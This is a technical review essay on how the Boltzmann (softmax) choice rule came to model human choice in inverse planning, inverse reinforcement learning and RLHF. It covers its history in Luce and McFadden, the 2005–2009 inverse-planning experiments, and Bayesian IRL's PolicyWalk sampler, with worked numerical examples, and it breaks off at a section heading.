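# How Boltzmann rationality became the standard model of human choice in inverse planning, inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

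## The softmax choice rule and what preference learners use it for

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value to them. They are most likely to choose the best option, but they sometimes choose worse ones, and they make large mistakes less often than small ones. The formula is called the softmax choice rule. Boltzmann rationality is named after Ludwig Boltzmann because the same formula is used in statistical mechanics to give the probability of finding a physical system in a state of a given energy.

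Researchers building systems that learn what people want use the softmax rule to infer values from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on human values. It could have become so common because it predicts people well or because it is easy to compute with, and the two explanations require different evidence.

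### Why a learner needs a choice rule

Suppose a woman walks to work along the river. She may like the river, she may be avoiding a dog on the main street, or she may have forgotten to turn left. Her walk fits all three explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and accounts for all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the observed behaviour no matter what the reward is. The same walk therefore fits a woman who wants exactly what she does, one who wants nothing, and one who wants the opposite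 and fails at every step. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because these degenerate explanations are among the simplest available.

The learner therefore has to assume an observation model, which specifies how probable each human action or answer is, given the person's true reward. It can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis about the reward, in proportion to how probable the person's choice was under that hypothesis.

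The obvious observation model assumes that people always pick the best option. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the earliest work on inferring rewards, by Ng and Russell in 2000, did not discuss how the person arrived at the behaviour and so implicitly took it to be optimal. As a probability model, this assumption fails as soon as someone makes a mistake. Suppose the woman cares only about a short walk, takes the shorter route on ninety-nine mornings and absent-mindedly takes the longer one on the hundredth. If people always choose perfectly, someone who wants only a short walk has zero probability of taking the longer route. Bayes' rule therefore gives the correct hypothesis zero probability, and no number of further short walks can raise it. The remaining explanation is something like indifference between the two routes.

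Most research on this problem describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting well, or in some specified way, afterwards. For example, the Q-value of turning left at the corner includes the rewards from the rest of the walk. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In cognitive science, inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals by inverting a model of how it plans, and psychologists offer it as a theory of how people understand each other.

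Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements of behaviour. Engineers fit a reward model to these judgements, which is a network that gives a numerical score to a behaviour or a text, and then train a system to score well on it. According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, feedback is much easier to give than demonstrations, and the person giving it does not need to be good at the task.

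The softmax rule can serve as the observation model in all of this work, whether the options are single moves, whole routes, video clips or two answers from a chatbot. Using it to interpret people's choices makes an empirical claim about how people choose. Reinforcement learning also uses the formula to select a machine's own actions, often to make it explore, but that is a design decision and needs no evidence about people.

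### The rule in numbers

For a person choosing among options with values v, the rule reads:

P(c) = exp(β × v(c)) / [sum over all options k of exp(β × v(k))]

The sum in the denominator is the partition function, which makes the probabilities add to 1, and β is the rationality coefficient. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the person picks the options with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 2, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At β = 0, each option has a probability of one third, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

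With two options the formula simplifies to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v(a) − v(b))))

which is the logistic function of the difference in value. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 2. Statisticians call this two-option form the Bradley–Terry model. The function that turns a difference in value into a probability of preference is the link function, and here it is logistic.

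Preference learners run the rule backwards to infer values from choices. If someone picks tea over coffee eight times in ten, the odds are four to one, and the gap in value that makes those choices most probable is ln(4)/β, or about 1.39 if β = 1 and 0.69 if β = 2. The choices alone don't determine which is right. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward, so a claim about the right β means nothing until someone fixes the scale. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice in RLHF treats β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

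If the tea drinker picks tea ten times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The softmax rule can measure how strong a preference is only if the chooser makes a few mistakes, whereas a single mistake would rule out perfect choice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the general condition for finite estimates: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other at least once.

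### From chess tournaments to travel demand

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the two-option form at the end of the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In their model, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If an item's value is the logarithm of its strength, this becomes the logistic formula above. The Elo ratings now used in chess are closely related.

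Psychologists developed the version for longer lists of options. In 1957, Roger Shepard studied how people confuse similar stimuli and modeled the probability of a response using an exponentially decaying similarity, divided by the sum of the similarities to all the candidates. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the ratio form from his choice axiom, which requires the remaining options to keep their relative shares when one is removed. Suppose a diner orders fish 40% of the time, curry 40% and pasta 20% from the full menu. If the curry runs out, fish must rise to 0.4/0.6, or 67%, and pasta to 33%. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds for every possible menu exactly when each dish has a fixed positive number and the diner picks it with probability proportional to that number.

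Luce's axiom implies that those numbers are exponentials only with a further assumption, which Pitis spells out, that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. If a gap of 1 gives odds of r to 1, a gap of 2 must give odds of r squared to 1, because the odds multiply across an option halfway between. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, and β is the only free parameter. So the softmax rule is Luce's axiom plus a claim about the scale on which people compare values. Luce meant his axiom to describe human choice, while Pitis uses his own set of axioms to say how an artificial agent should choose, and is explicit about the difference.

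Economists call the rule multinomial logit, and Daniel McFadden made it a working tool for questions such as how people choose a mode of travel. He later recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce in search of a practical way to estimate choice probabilities from the attributes of the options. In this tradition, each option has an average value plus a random term, and people always choose the option with the highest total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that when the random terms are independent and identically distributed, the softmax formula follows if and only if they have a particular skewed distribution, which he calls Weibull and later writers usually call Gumbel.

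McFadden also noted that the randomness has two mathematically indistinguishable interpretations. One person's tastes may vary randomly from one choice to the next, or an experimenter may be sampling people whose tastes are fixed but differ from one another. He liked the second interpretation because it left everyone perfectly rational. Pooling comparisons from many annotators creates the same ambiguity, since a low β can mean that individuals are careless or that they disagree.

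Other researchers have derived the same formula from the principle of maximum entropy and from models that penalize a chooser for gathering information. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty motivations for the two-option form alone, including one based on the British playground game of conkers. None of these arguments involves checking the formula against what people choose.

### Red buses and blue buses

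Under the softmax rule, the odds of choosing option a over option b are exp(β × (v(a) − v(b))). No third option appears in that expression, so adding or removing one does not change the odds. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), lets an analyst estimate values from one menu and predict choices from another.

It also produces a well-known absurdity. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking the red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. The three options have equal value, so the rule gives each a probability of one third. A sensible forecast would leave driving at a half and split the other half between the buses.

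The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960 in a review of Luce's book, though the version with buses came later. McFadden illustrated it with two bicycles and a pony, and concluded more broadly that any formula has the same defect if it uses only the average value of each option and ignores how similar the options are. Replacing the exponential with another function therefore does not fix the problem. In *Econometrica*, the abstract of *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) called the logit model "extremely attractive because of its computational simplicity" and its independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". The economists Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer write that experiments have since documented systematic violations of Luce's model, with Debreu's the best known.

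All this predates the rule's use in preference learning by decades, but later work sometimes misreports or overlooks the older literature. Cundy and Filan wrongly describe Boltzmann rationality as violating IIA, and they credit the principle to Debreu, who criticized it. Pitis finds that the foundational results are sparsely cited in reinforcement learning.

The objection matters more when many of the options are near-duplicates, as with whole routes through a city that differ by one turning. Pitis gives an example in which a language model has eleven equally good candidate replies, ten of them paraphrases of each other. The rule puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrased reply and 9% on the distinct one. The objection matters less when the options are single moves such as north, south, east and west.

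When there are only two options, IIA imposes no constraint, because there is no third option to remove. Pitis notes that any increasing function of the difference in value then satisfies it, so Luce's axiom gives no reason to favor the logistic curve for the pairwise comparisons typical of RLHF. The Bradley–Terry model still implies something testable about such data, that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at three to one and B to C at two to one, they should prefer A to C at six to one under the model. Testing this on real comparisons takes precise measurement. If one step in value gives a preference probability of 0.73, two steps give 0.88 under the logistic curve and 0.89 under Louis Thurstone's older rule, which uses the normal curve.

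### Four yardsticks

Researchers could have adopted the rule for three computational properties, whether or not it describes people accurately. One is tractability, which means that the learner can compute the likelihood, the probability that the rule gives to the observed choices. This depends on the partition function, which has two terms when a person chooses between two chatbot answers. When the options are all the twenty-step routes with four possible moves at each step, it has about 1.1 trillion terms, too many to add up one at a time. Even with only four actions to choose from, the learner needs their Q-values, which generally means solving the planning problem again for each reward it considers.

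Because the logistic rule is differentiable, a learner can improve its estimate in small steps by following the gradient of the likelihood. Perfect choice gives each observation a probability of one or zero, with a jump between them and no slope on either side. The logistic rule has a slope everywhere. Widening the estimated gap in favor of the chosen option raises the log-probability of that choice at a rate of β times one minus the probability the model had given it. At β = 1, the gradient is 0.27 for a choice the model gave a probability of 0.73, and 0.73 in the other direction for the opposite choice.

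Convexity means that the loss, which training minimizes, has no false minima where a search could get stuck. McFadden reports that the log-likelihood of the logit model is strictly concave, which makes its negative, the loss, convex. He concludes that efficient programs are possible, and he lists in a footnote five that were already available in 1976 for machines such as the IBM 360. The result requires value to be a weighted sum of measured attributes. Convexity is no longer guaranteed when the values come from a neural network, or from a planner that takes maxima over future actions.

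Empirical fit is how well the rule predicts human choices compared with other rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among the systematic departures from optimal choice that a noise model leaves out. The softmax rule treats errors as independent, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. Suppose a smoker would be better off by one unit of value refusing each cigarette, but accepts ten in a row. At β = 1, those choices favour the false hypothesis that smoking is better by one unit over the true one by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. A researcher cannot detect this error from the ten choices alone. Detecting it requires choices by people whose goals are known by some other means, for instance because an experimenter paid them to reach a stated target, and a rival rule fitted to the same choices.

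## Inverse planning in cognitive science, 2005 to 2009

Psychologists needed a choice rule to explain how people infer someone's goal from their movements, a different purpose from that of the engineers who later used the same rule. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) that observers do this by inverse planning, a name they took from the idea that vision is inverse graphics. In their theory, the softmax rule describes the planner that the observer imagines, so it is a claim about what people expect of others.

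### A soft principle of rationality

The theory grew out of experiments on infants. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed infants a circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object, then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it went straight, which suggests that the detour surprised them. Infants who had watched the same jumps with nothing in the way looked equally long at both paths. Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect agents to reach their goals efficiently, and they described the infants' inference almost as a deduction from that principle.

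Baker and colleagues thought deduction was the wrong model because an observer's confidence comes in degrees. They told sixteen adults that a mouse had learned to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese, and showed them four runs. In one condition, the runs fitted that description. In the other, the mouse ran to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box each time before turning to the cheese. After one run, observers in both conditions expected a direct route from a new starting point. In the second condition, each further run made them more confident that the mouse would go to the spot first.

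To reproduce judgements like these, a model has to give a probability to every move under every goal, including moves that are bad for that goal, and it has to work in new mazes. Earlier probabilistic methods learned what agents do from examples and failed when a wall was moved. A softmax over Q-values meets both requirements. Baker and colleagues gave one reason for it when they introduced it, that it allows for "inevitable sources of suboptimal planning, or unexplained deviations from the direct path". That justifies putting some noise in the model, but it does not favour the exponential over alternatives such as a lapse rate, a fixed probability that the agent moves at random.

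The 2005 paper cites no source for the formula. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) notes that the formula is sometimes known as a Boltzmann policy, but cites a textbook only for the algorithm that computes it. It also suggests that people's intuitive theory of planning approximates the models of decision making that economists and psychologists have proposed. Yet the group's 2005, 2007 and 2009 papers cite neither Luce nor McFadden.

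### From a maze to a probability for each goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested the theory most thoroughly in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They modelled a maze as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's possible positions on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The agent can stay put or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall does not block. The cost of a step is proportional to its distance, 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. Standing still also costs 1, and the costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. An agent that minimizes its total cost therefore takes the shortest path.

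For each candidate goal, the model computes the value of every square. In the 2005 version, this is the expected cost of getting from that square to the goal for an agent that keeps making softmax errors on the way. The values and the choice probabilities depend on each other, so an algorithm called value iteration updates them until they settle. Q-values here are negative because they add up expected costs. The softmax rule then gives each step a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed steps gives the likelihood of the path, which Bayes' rule combines with the goal's prior probability.

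Suppose the goal lies five squares due east across open ground. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent makes no mistakes after its next step. The total cost is then 5 if the agent steps east, about 5.83 if it steps northeast, 6 if it stands still and 7 if it steps west. At β = 2, the agent steps east with a probability of 0.60. At β = 0.5, that probability falls to 0.21.

If there is a second possible goal five squares to the west, one step east multiplies the odds in favour of the eastern goal by exp(2β), which is about 55 at β = 2 and 2.7 at β = 0.5. So β also determines how quickly an observer using this model becomes confident about the goal.

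All of this is easy to compute in a small maze. The partition function has at most nine terms, and the planning problem, which has to be solved once for each goal, covers a grid of only 153 squares.

### The experiments of 2009

In Experiment 1, sixteen people from the MIT subject pool watched 99 short animations in which an "alien" moved through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The task in Experiment 2 was harder. Participants saw 95 displays of longer paths and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point, giving sixteen judgements per item.

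 The second group also came from the MIT pool.

Baker and colleagues compared four models. In M1, the alien has one fixed goal. In M2, the goal can change with a small probability at each step. In M3, the alien can have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. H is a heuristic based only on the latest move, implemented as a version of M2 in which the goal can change freely at every step. They fitted each model's parameters on one part of the stimuli and correlated its predictions with the average ratings on the rest.

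| Model | What the alien wants | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Best β in Experiments 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| M2 | A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| M3 | A final goal, perhaps with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 2.5 and 1.0 |
| H | Whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

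The models' predictions differed in the mazes with a gap in the wall. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut. They kept this preference while the next steps fitted both goals equally well. H could not reproduce this because it uses only the latest move. If the alien then turned clearly toward B, participants switched to B at once, while M1 still assigned A a higher probability because of the earlier steps.

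M1 and M3 did badly in Experiment 2 because they allow only one final goal per path. Each therefore produces the same prediction at every point along a path, while participants' answers changed from point to point.

In Experiment 3, 23 participants watched an alien travel to a marked goal up to four times, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. In some conditions the alien had kept making a detour through the same square. Participants expected it to make the detour again, and their expectation was stronger when the detour was longer and when the alien had made it from several starting places. Only M3 could represent such a habit, while M1 always predicted the direct route.

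### What the correlations leave open

All four models, including the heuristic, use the same softmax planner, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.95 in Experiment 2 comes from their different assumptions about goals. None of the experiments tested the softmax rule against a lapse rate or any other account of error.

The results that look most like evidence for graded errors do not distinguish the softmax rule from a lapse rate either. A lapse rate also predicts that longer detours will suggest a subgoal more strongly, because explaining a longer detour without a subgoal requires more lapses. A better test would hold the number of wrong steps fixed and vary how bad they are. In the open-ground example at β = 2, the softmax rule makes a step north about three times as likely as a step west, whereas a lapse rate makes them equally likely.

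Even the amount of noise made little difference to the fit. In 2007, Baker and colleagues had tried values of β from 0.25 to 4 on what appear to be the same first two experiments. Over that sixteenfold range, the fixed-goal model's correlation in Experiment 1 stayed between 0.78 and 0.83. Letting the goal change raised the best correlation to 0.98. If so large a change in the amount of noise barely affects the fit, a change in the shape of the noise would be hard to detect. Experiment 3 was even less sensitive, because the researchers standardised the model's log odds before comparing them with the ratings, so doubling all the log odds would have made no difference.

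In Experiment 1, M1 fitted best at β = 0.5 and M2 at β = 2.0, although both were explaining judgements about the same aliens. M1 can explain a detour only as an error, so it fits best with a high level of noise. M2 can also explain a detour as a change of goal, so it needs much less noise. The extra noise in M1 made up for the goals it left out. The same thing can happen to anyone who estimates β from real behaviour with too short a list of possible motives. If the list leaves out an errand that explains someone's detour, the estimated β may be too low and the person may appear careless.

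M2's best value of β fell from 2.0 to 0.5 between the first two experiments, even though the paths came from the same set. Baker and colleagues offer two explanations. The instructions for Experiment 2 told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led them to expect more erratic behaviour. The retrospective task may also have been harder and left participants less sure of their answers, in which case β was measuring the participants' uncertainty.

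The experimenters designed every path, so the data include no routes that participants chose. The correlations are good evidence that observers expect roughly efficient movement and weigh a whole path in a graded way, but they are not evidence that people choose by the softmax rule, because testing that requires data on people's own choices. Baker and colleagues said future research should test, among other assumptions, that agents choose probabilistically according to expected value. They also said that people's model of other minds might be simpler than the truth, as their intuitive physics is.

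### Helpers, hinderers and food trucks

Later work on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, used the same planner. Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended it to social goals in *Help or Hinder* (2009). A helper's reward rises with the other agent's expected reward, while a hinderer's falls. Both choose by softmax, with β set to 2. The researchers did not refit this value and attributed it to the group's 2005 paper, which does not state a value for β.

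Twenty adults judged 96 clips of a large agent and a small one in a maze. The model's predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.83, against 0.77 for a regression on ten visual cues such as distance and change of distance. The gap was larger when the task was to tell helping from hindering, at 0.73 against 0.44. These results support inverse planning, but the regression had no planner, so the comparison could not test the softmax part of the model.

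In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs to inverse planning. In their main example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted the Mexican truck, which is nowhere in the scene, and had thought it might be around the corner. To reach the same conclusion, the model has to plan for an agent that cannot see everything and updates its beliefs as it walks.

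By then the softmax had a second justification. As well as capturing departures from ideal behaviour, it allowed observers' inferences to be "correspondingly weaker or more graded". Baker and colleagues fitted β to the observers' judgements and obtained 2.5 in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. Across 73 scenarios in the first experiment, the model's cross-validated correlations were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version whose agent always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. The best β for that version was 9 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, a 36-fold difference, which again suggests that β was compensating for errors elsewhere in the model.

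The researchers produced 78 scenarios but left five out of the analysis because those five were inconsistent with a rational agent. The omission is defensible in a study of how people attribute beliefs, but it makes the study less informative about the softmax rule, because a theory of error is most needed to explain apparently irrational behaviour.

They also considered why a model of near-rational agents fits so well when psychologists have documented many departures from expected utility. People may be efficient at walking to food because the task is ancient and well practised. Alternatively, observers may overestimate how rational other people are. In that case, inverse planning would describe observers' judgments correctly even though it misdescribed the people they observe, and a machine that copied those judgments would also overestimate people's rationality.

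### Limited planning in place of random action

A softmax agent knows the value of every option but sometimes chooses a worse one. People often make mistakes earlier, while planning, because they have not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models these planning errors. Its agent searches for a plan until it has examined a randomly drawn number of states. It then follows the resulting partial plan with no noise in its actions, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

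The two accounts differ most over backtracking. In one of their mazes, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. It picks up a key, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. An agent that plans only a short way ahead would do this. When the agent turned back, human observers switched their guess to the blue gem, and so did the limited-planning model. A softmax baseline still gave the yellow gem a high probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that an agent with random action noise is fairly likely to undo its earlier steps, so an observer learns little from seeing it turn back.

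The limited-planning model correlated with human judgements at 0.89 over ten paths, six of them suboptimal or failed, while the softmax baseline correlated at 0.51. This test finally compared the softmax rule with another theory of error. However, it was a pilot with eight people, and the researchers ran the baseline at a default β of 1, whereas Baker and colleagues had fitted β to the judgements. The baseline also gave the agent a single fixed goal, as M1 does. M2 had handled sudden turns well by letting the goal change, but the researchers didn't test a model like it. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the baseline's fixed goal.

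The usual argument that softmax planning is convenient also fails in some of these tasks. The softmax baseline was a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which has to solve the planning problem for each goal before the first observation. In the maze with gems, which has around 100,000 states, this took 3,326 seconds and the solution still did not converge, while the limited-planning model started up in 3.3 seconds. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, the baseline was faster, taking 2.2 seconds compared with 13 for the limited-planning model. The mazes used from 2005 to 2009 were small enough for softmax planning to need little computation. With limited planning, however, the learner can no longer compute the probability of each goal exactly and has to approximate it with a sample of hypothetical plans.

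Zhi-Xuan and colleagues kept the softmax but moved it from the agent's actions to its search for a plan. The probability that the agent examines a state next falls exponentially with the estimated cost of a plan through that state.

Some later models in this line apply the Boltzmann rule to actions again. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models agents as choosing by softmax over the estimated costs of plans. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) combines the 2020 inference algorithm with a "planning temperature" of 0.5. The paper sets this value in advance and keeps it the same in four experiments, without fitting it to participants. This protects the model from overfitting but gives no estimate of how noisy people are. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on learning from a few demonstrations, applies the rule to both the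 demonstrator's choice of strategy and its execution, under the heading "Boltzmann All The Way Down".

Other researchers infer the limits on an agent's thinking. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what an agent attends to from its actions, and show that this approach differs systematically from standard inverse reinforcement learning. Their driving scenes came from real recordings, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were trained software agents. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) likewise aims to recover the parameters of an agent's limited planning instead of its goals.

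Agreement with human observers is still a standard test of such models. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), sixty participants watched an agent's first action on a set of coloured blocks and judged which of two arrangements it was aiming for, or saw the arrangement and judged which action had come first. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.88.

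## Bayesian and gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning, 2007

Inferred goals were useful to engineers because a robot that has learned an expert's reward function can plan for situations the expert never faced, which a robot that only copies the expert's moves cannot do. Two papers published in 2007 brought the softmax rule into this work, and neither cites the other. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needed a probability for every action that an imperfect expert might take. Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, needed a differentiable function so that they could improve a guess about the reward in small steps.

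### The optimal expert

Both papers built on *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which aimed to recover a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Ng and Russell assumed that the expert's policy, the rule that gives an action for each state, is optimal. The reward must then give no action a higher Q-value than the expert's action in any state, if the expert's policy is followed afterwards, as Choi and Kim restate the condition in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). For a known policy, the Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities, and Ng and Russell could use linear programming to search for a solution.

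The inequalities have too many solutions. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies all of them because it makes all actions equally good. Any reward that satisfies them also does so when multiplied by ten. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To address it, they preferred rewards under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That avoids the zero reward, but the expert's behaviour contains no evidence that the margin is wide. For example, someone who always takes the quicker of two routes would do so whether it saved an hour or a minute.

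Mistakes make the problem worse because a single one rules out the true reward, as it did for the woman walking to work. Suppose a courier passes the same fork four times, taking the left road three times and the right road once. All four choices are optimal only if the two roads are equally good, as they are under the zero reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a version for large state spaces that replaces the strict optimality requirement with a soft penalty, in case no reward in the chosen family can meet that requirement. The penalty lets the algorithm tolerate errors, but Bayesian inference also requires the probability of each error.

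### "Easy to reason with"

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximize total reward and that the expert's policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions. From the first, they conclude that an action should be more likely the higher its Q-value. They then write

P(action a in state s, given reward R) = exp(α × Q*(s, a, R)) / Z

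Here Q* is the Q-value when every later action is optimal, Z is a normalizing constant, and α is the rationality coefficient, which they describe as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They justify the distribution in one sentence: "This distribution satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with."

The first half of that sentence gives little reason to choose the exponential, since any rule that makes better actions more likely would also satisfy the assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir exclude only one kind of agent by name, one that explores with an "epsilon greedy" policy. Such an agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise picks one at random, so it has a lapse rate. They exclude it because an agent that explores on purpose is not maximizing its reward, and they offer no evidence about how people's errors are distributed.

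That leaves ease as the only reason for choosing the exponential in particular. They cite neither Luce nor McFadden. They do cite an economics article, *Do people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality?*, but only to point out a connection with preference elicitation.

The formula is easy to work with because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. Apart from the normalizing constants, the likelihood of the expert's observed actions depends only on the sum of their Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir compare this sum to the energy of a physical system with temperature 1/α. Using Q* also lets them rely on standard planning algorithms, but it oddly implies that the expert may make a mistake at the current step yet expects to act perfectly from then on. In the 2005 maze model of Baker and colleagues, by contrast, the agent's values account for its future errors.

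With the softmax likelihood, the courier's four choices give evidence about the reward. Suppose the left road is worth 1 more than the right under one candidate reward and 1 less under another. With α = 2, a courier with the first reward goes left with a probability of 0.88, so the probability of three lefts and one right in the observed order is 0.88³ × 0.12, or about 0.082. Under the second reward, it is about 0.0015. The ratio is e⁴, or about 55, so if the two rewards were equally plausible beforehand, the first now has a probability of 98%. A model of perfect choice would have ruled out both rewards, because each makes one road strictly better and the courier took both roads.

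The posterior probability of a reward is proportional to this likelihood times the reward's prior probability. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors, including a uniform prior and a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. They also show that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward under the Laplacian prior.

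### The PolicyWalk sampler

A posterior over rewards has one dimension for each state, which makes it impractical to tabulate. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it and average them. Because the value of a given policy is a linear function of the rewards, the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward. To find this policy, a learner needs only that average.

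An ordinary sampler would have to solve the planning problem from scratch at each reward it visits. PolicyWalk, their modified sampler, carries a policy along with it:

1. Pick a random reward vector on a grid, with one coordinate for each state.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that reward.
3. Pick a neighbouring reward vector on the grid at random.
4. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward. This requires solving linear equations but no planning.
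5. If some action now beats the one the policy prescribes, update the policy, starting from the old one. A small change in reward usually requires only a few steps of updating.
6. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so that a reward half as probable is accepted half the time.
7. Go back to step 3.

After enough steps, the walk visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Softmax makes step 6 possible because it gives every reward a positive probability. If the model assumed perfect choice, a single mistake would give almost every reward a probability of zero, and the walk would have almost no rewards to move to.

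### The normalizing constant

The likelihood of each observation has its own denominator, the partition function for that state, whose size depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir write these denominators as constants and absorb them into the constant from Bayes' rule. They then point out that the combined constant does not matter, because a sampler needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities. This is correct for the constant from Bayes' rule, which is the same for every reward, but wrong for the denominators, which do not cancel.

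In the courier example, omitting the denominators can change which reward fits best. Suppose the first candidate reward makes the left road worth 1 and the right road worth 0, while a third candidate makes both roads worth 5. The Q-values of the four observed choices sum to 3 under the first candidate and 20 under the third. Without the denominators, the third candidate is favored by a factor of e³⁴, or nearly 600 trillion, although it gives no reason to prefer either road. With the denominators, each choice has a probability of one half under the third candidate, and the four choices together have a probability of 0.063, slightly less than the 0.082 under the first.

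Without the denominators, the highest possible reward in every state scores best, whatever the expert did, because raising a reward can never lower Q*. That is one of the constant rewards that made Ng and Russell's problem degenerate. Correcting the sampler takes little extra computation when there are only a few actions, because step 4 has already computed the Q-values that go into the denominators. Choi and Kim include the denominators in their likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir do not state which version they ran.

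They do drop the denominators in their main theoretical result, a proof that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly, meaning that the number of steps it needs to approach the posterior grows only polynomially with the number of states, N. The proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by N. It uses a known theorem about random walks on a grid, which applies when the logarithm of the probability is not too steep and is concave to within some error. With rewards that small, the sum of Q-values stays within a fixed distance of a linear function, though it is not itself concave. The result still holds with the denominators restored, because their logarithms vary over a similarly narrow range and so only roughly double the permitted error.

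The cap on rewards is a bigger limitation. Ramachandran and Amir argue that it is "not really a restriction", because multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the softmax likelihood depends on α times the reward. With 1,000 states and a fixed α, dividing the rewards by 1,000 makes the modelled expert choose almost at random. Restoring the original behaviour would require an α 1,000 times larger, and the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with α. The proof therefore guarantees fast sampling only when each action provides little evidence about the reward.

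### Experts who were not people

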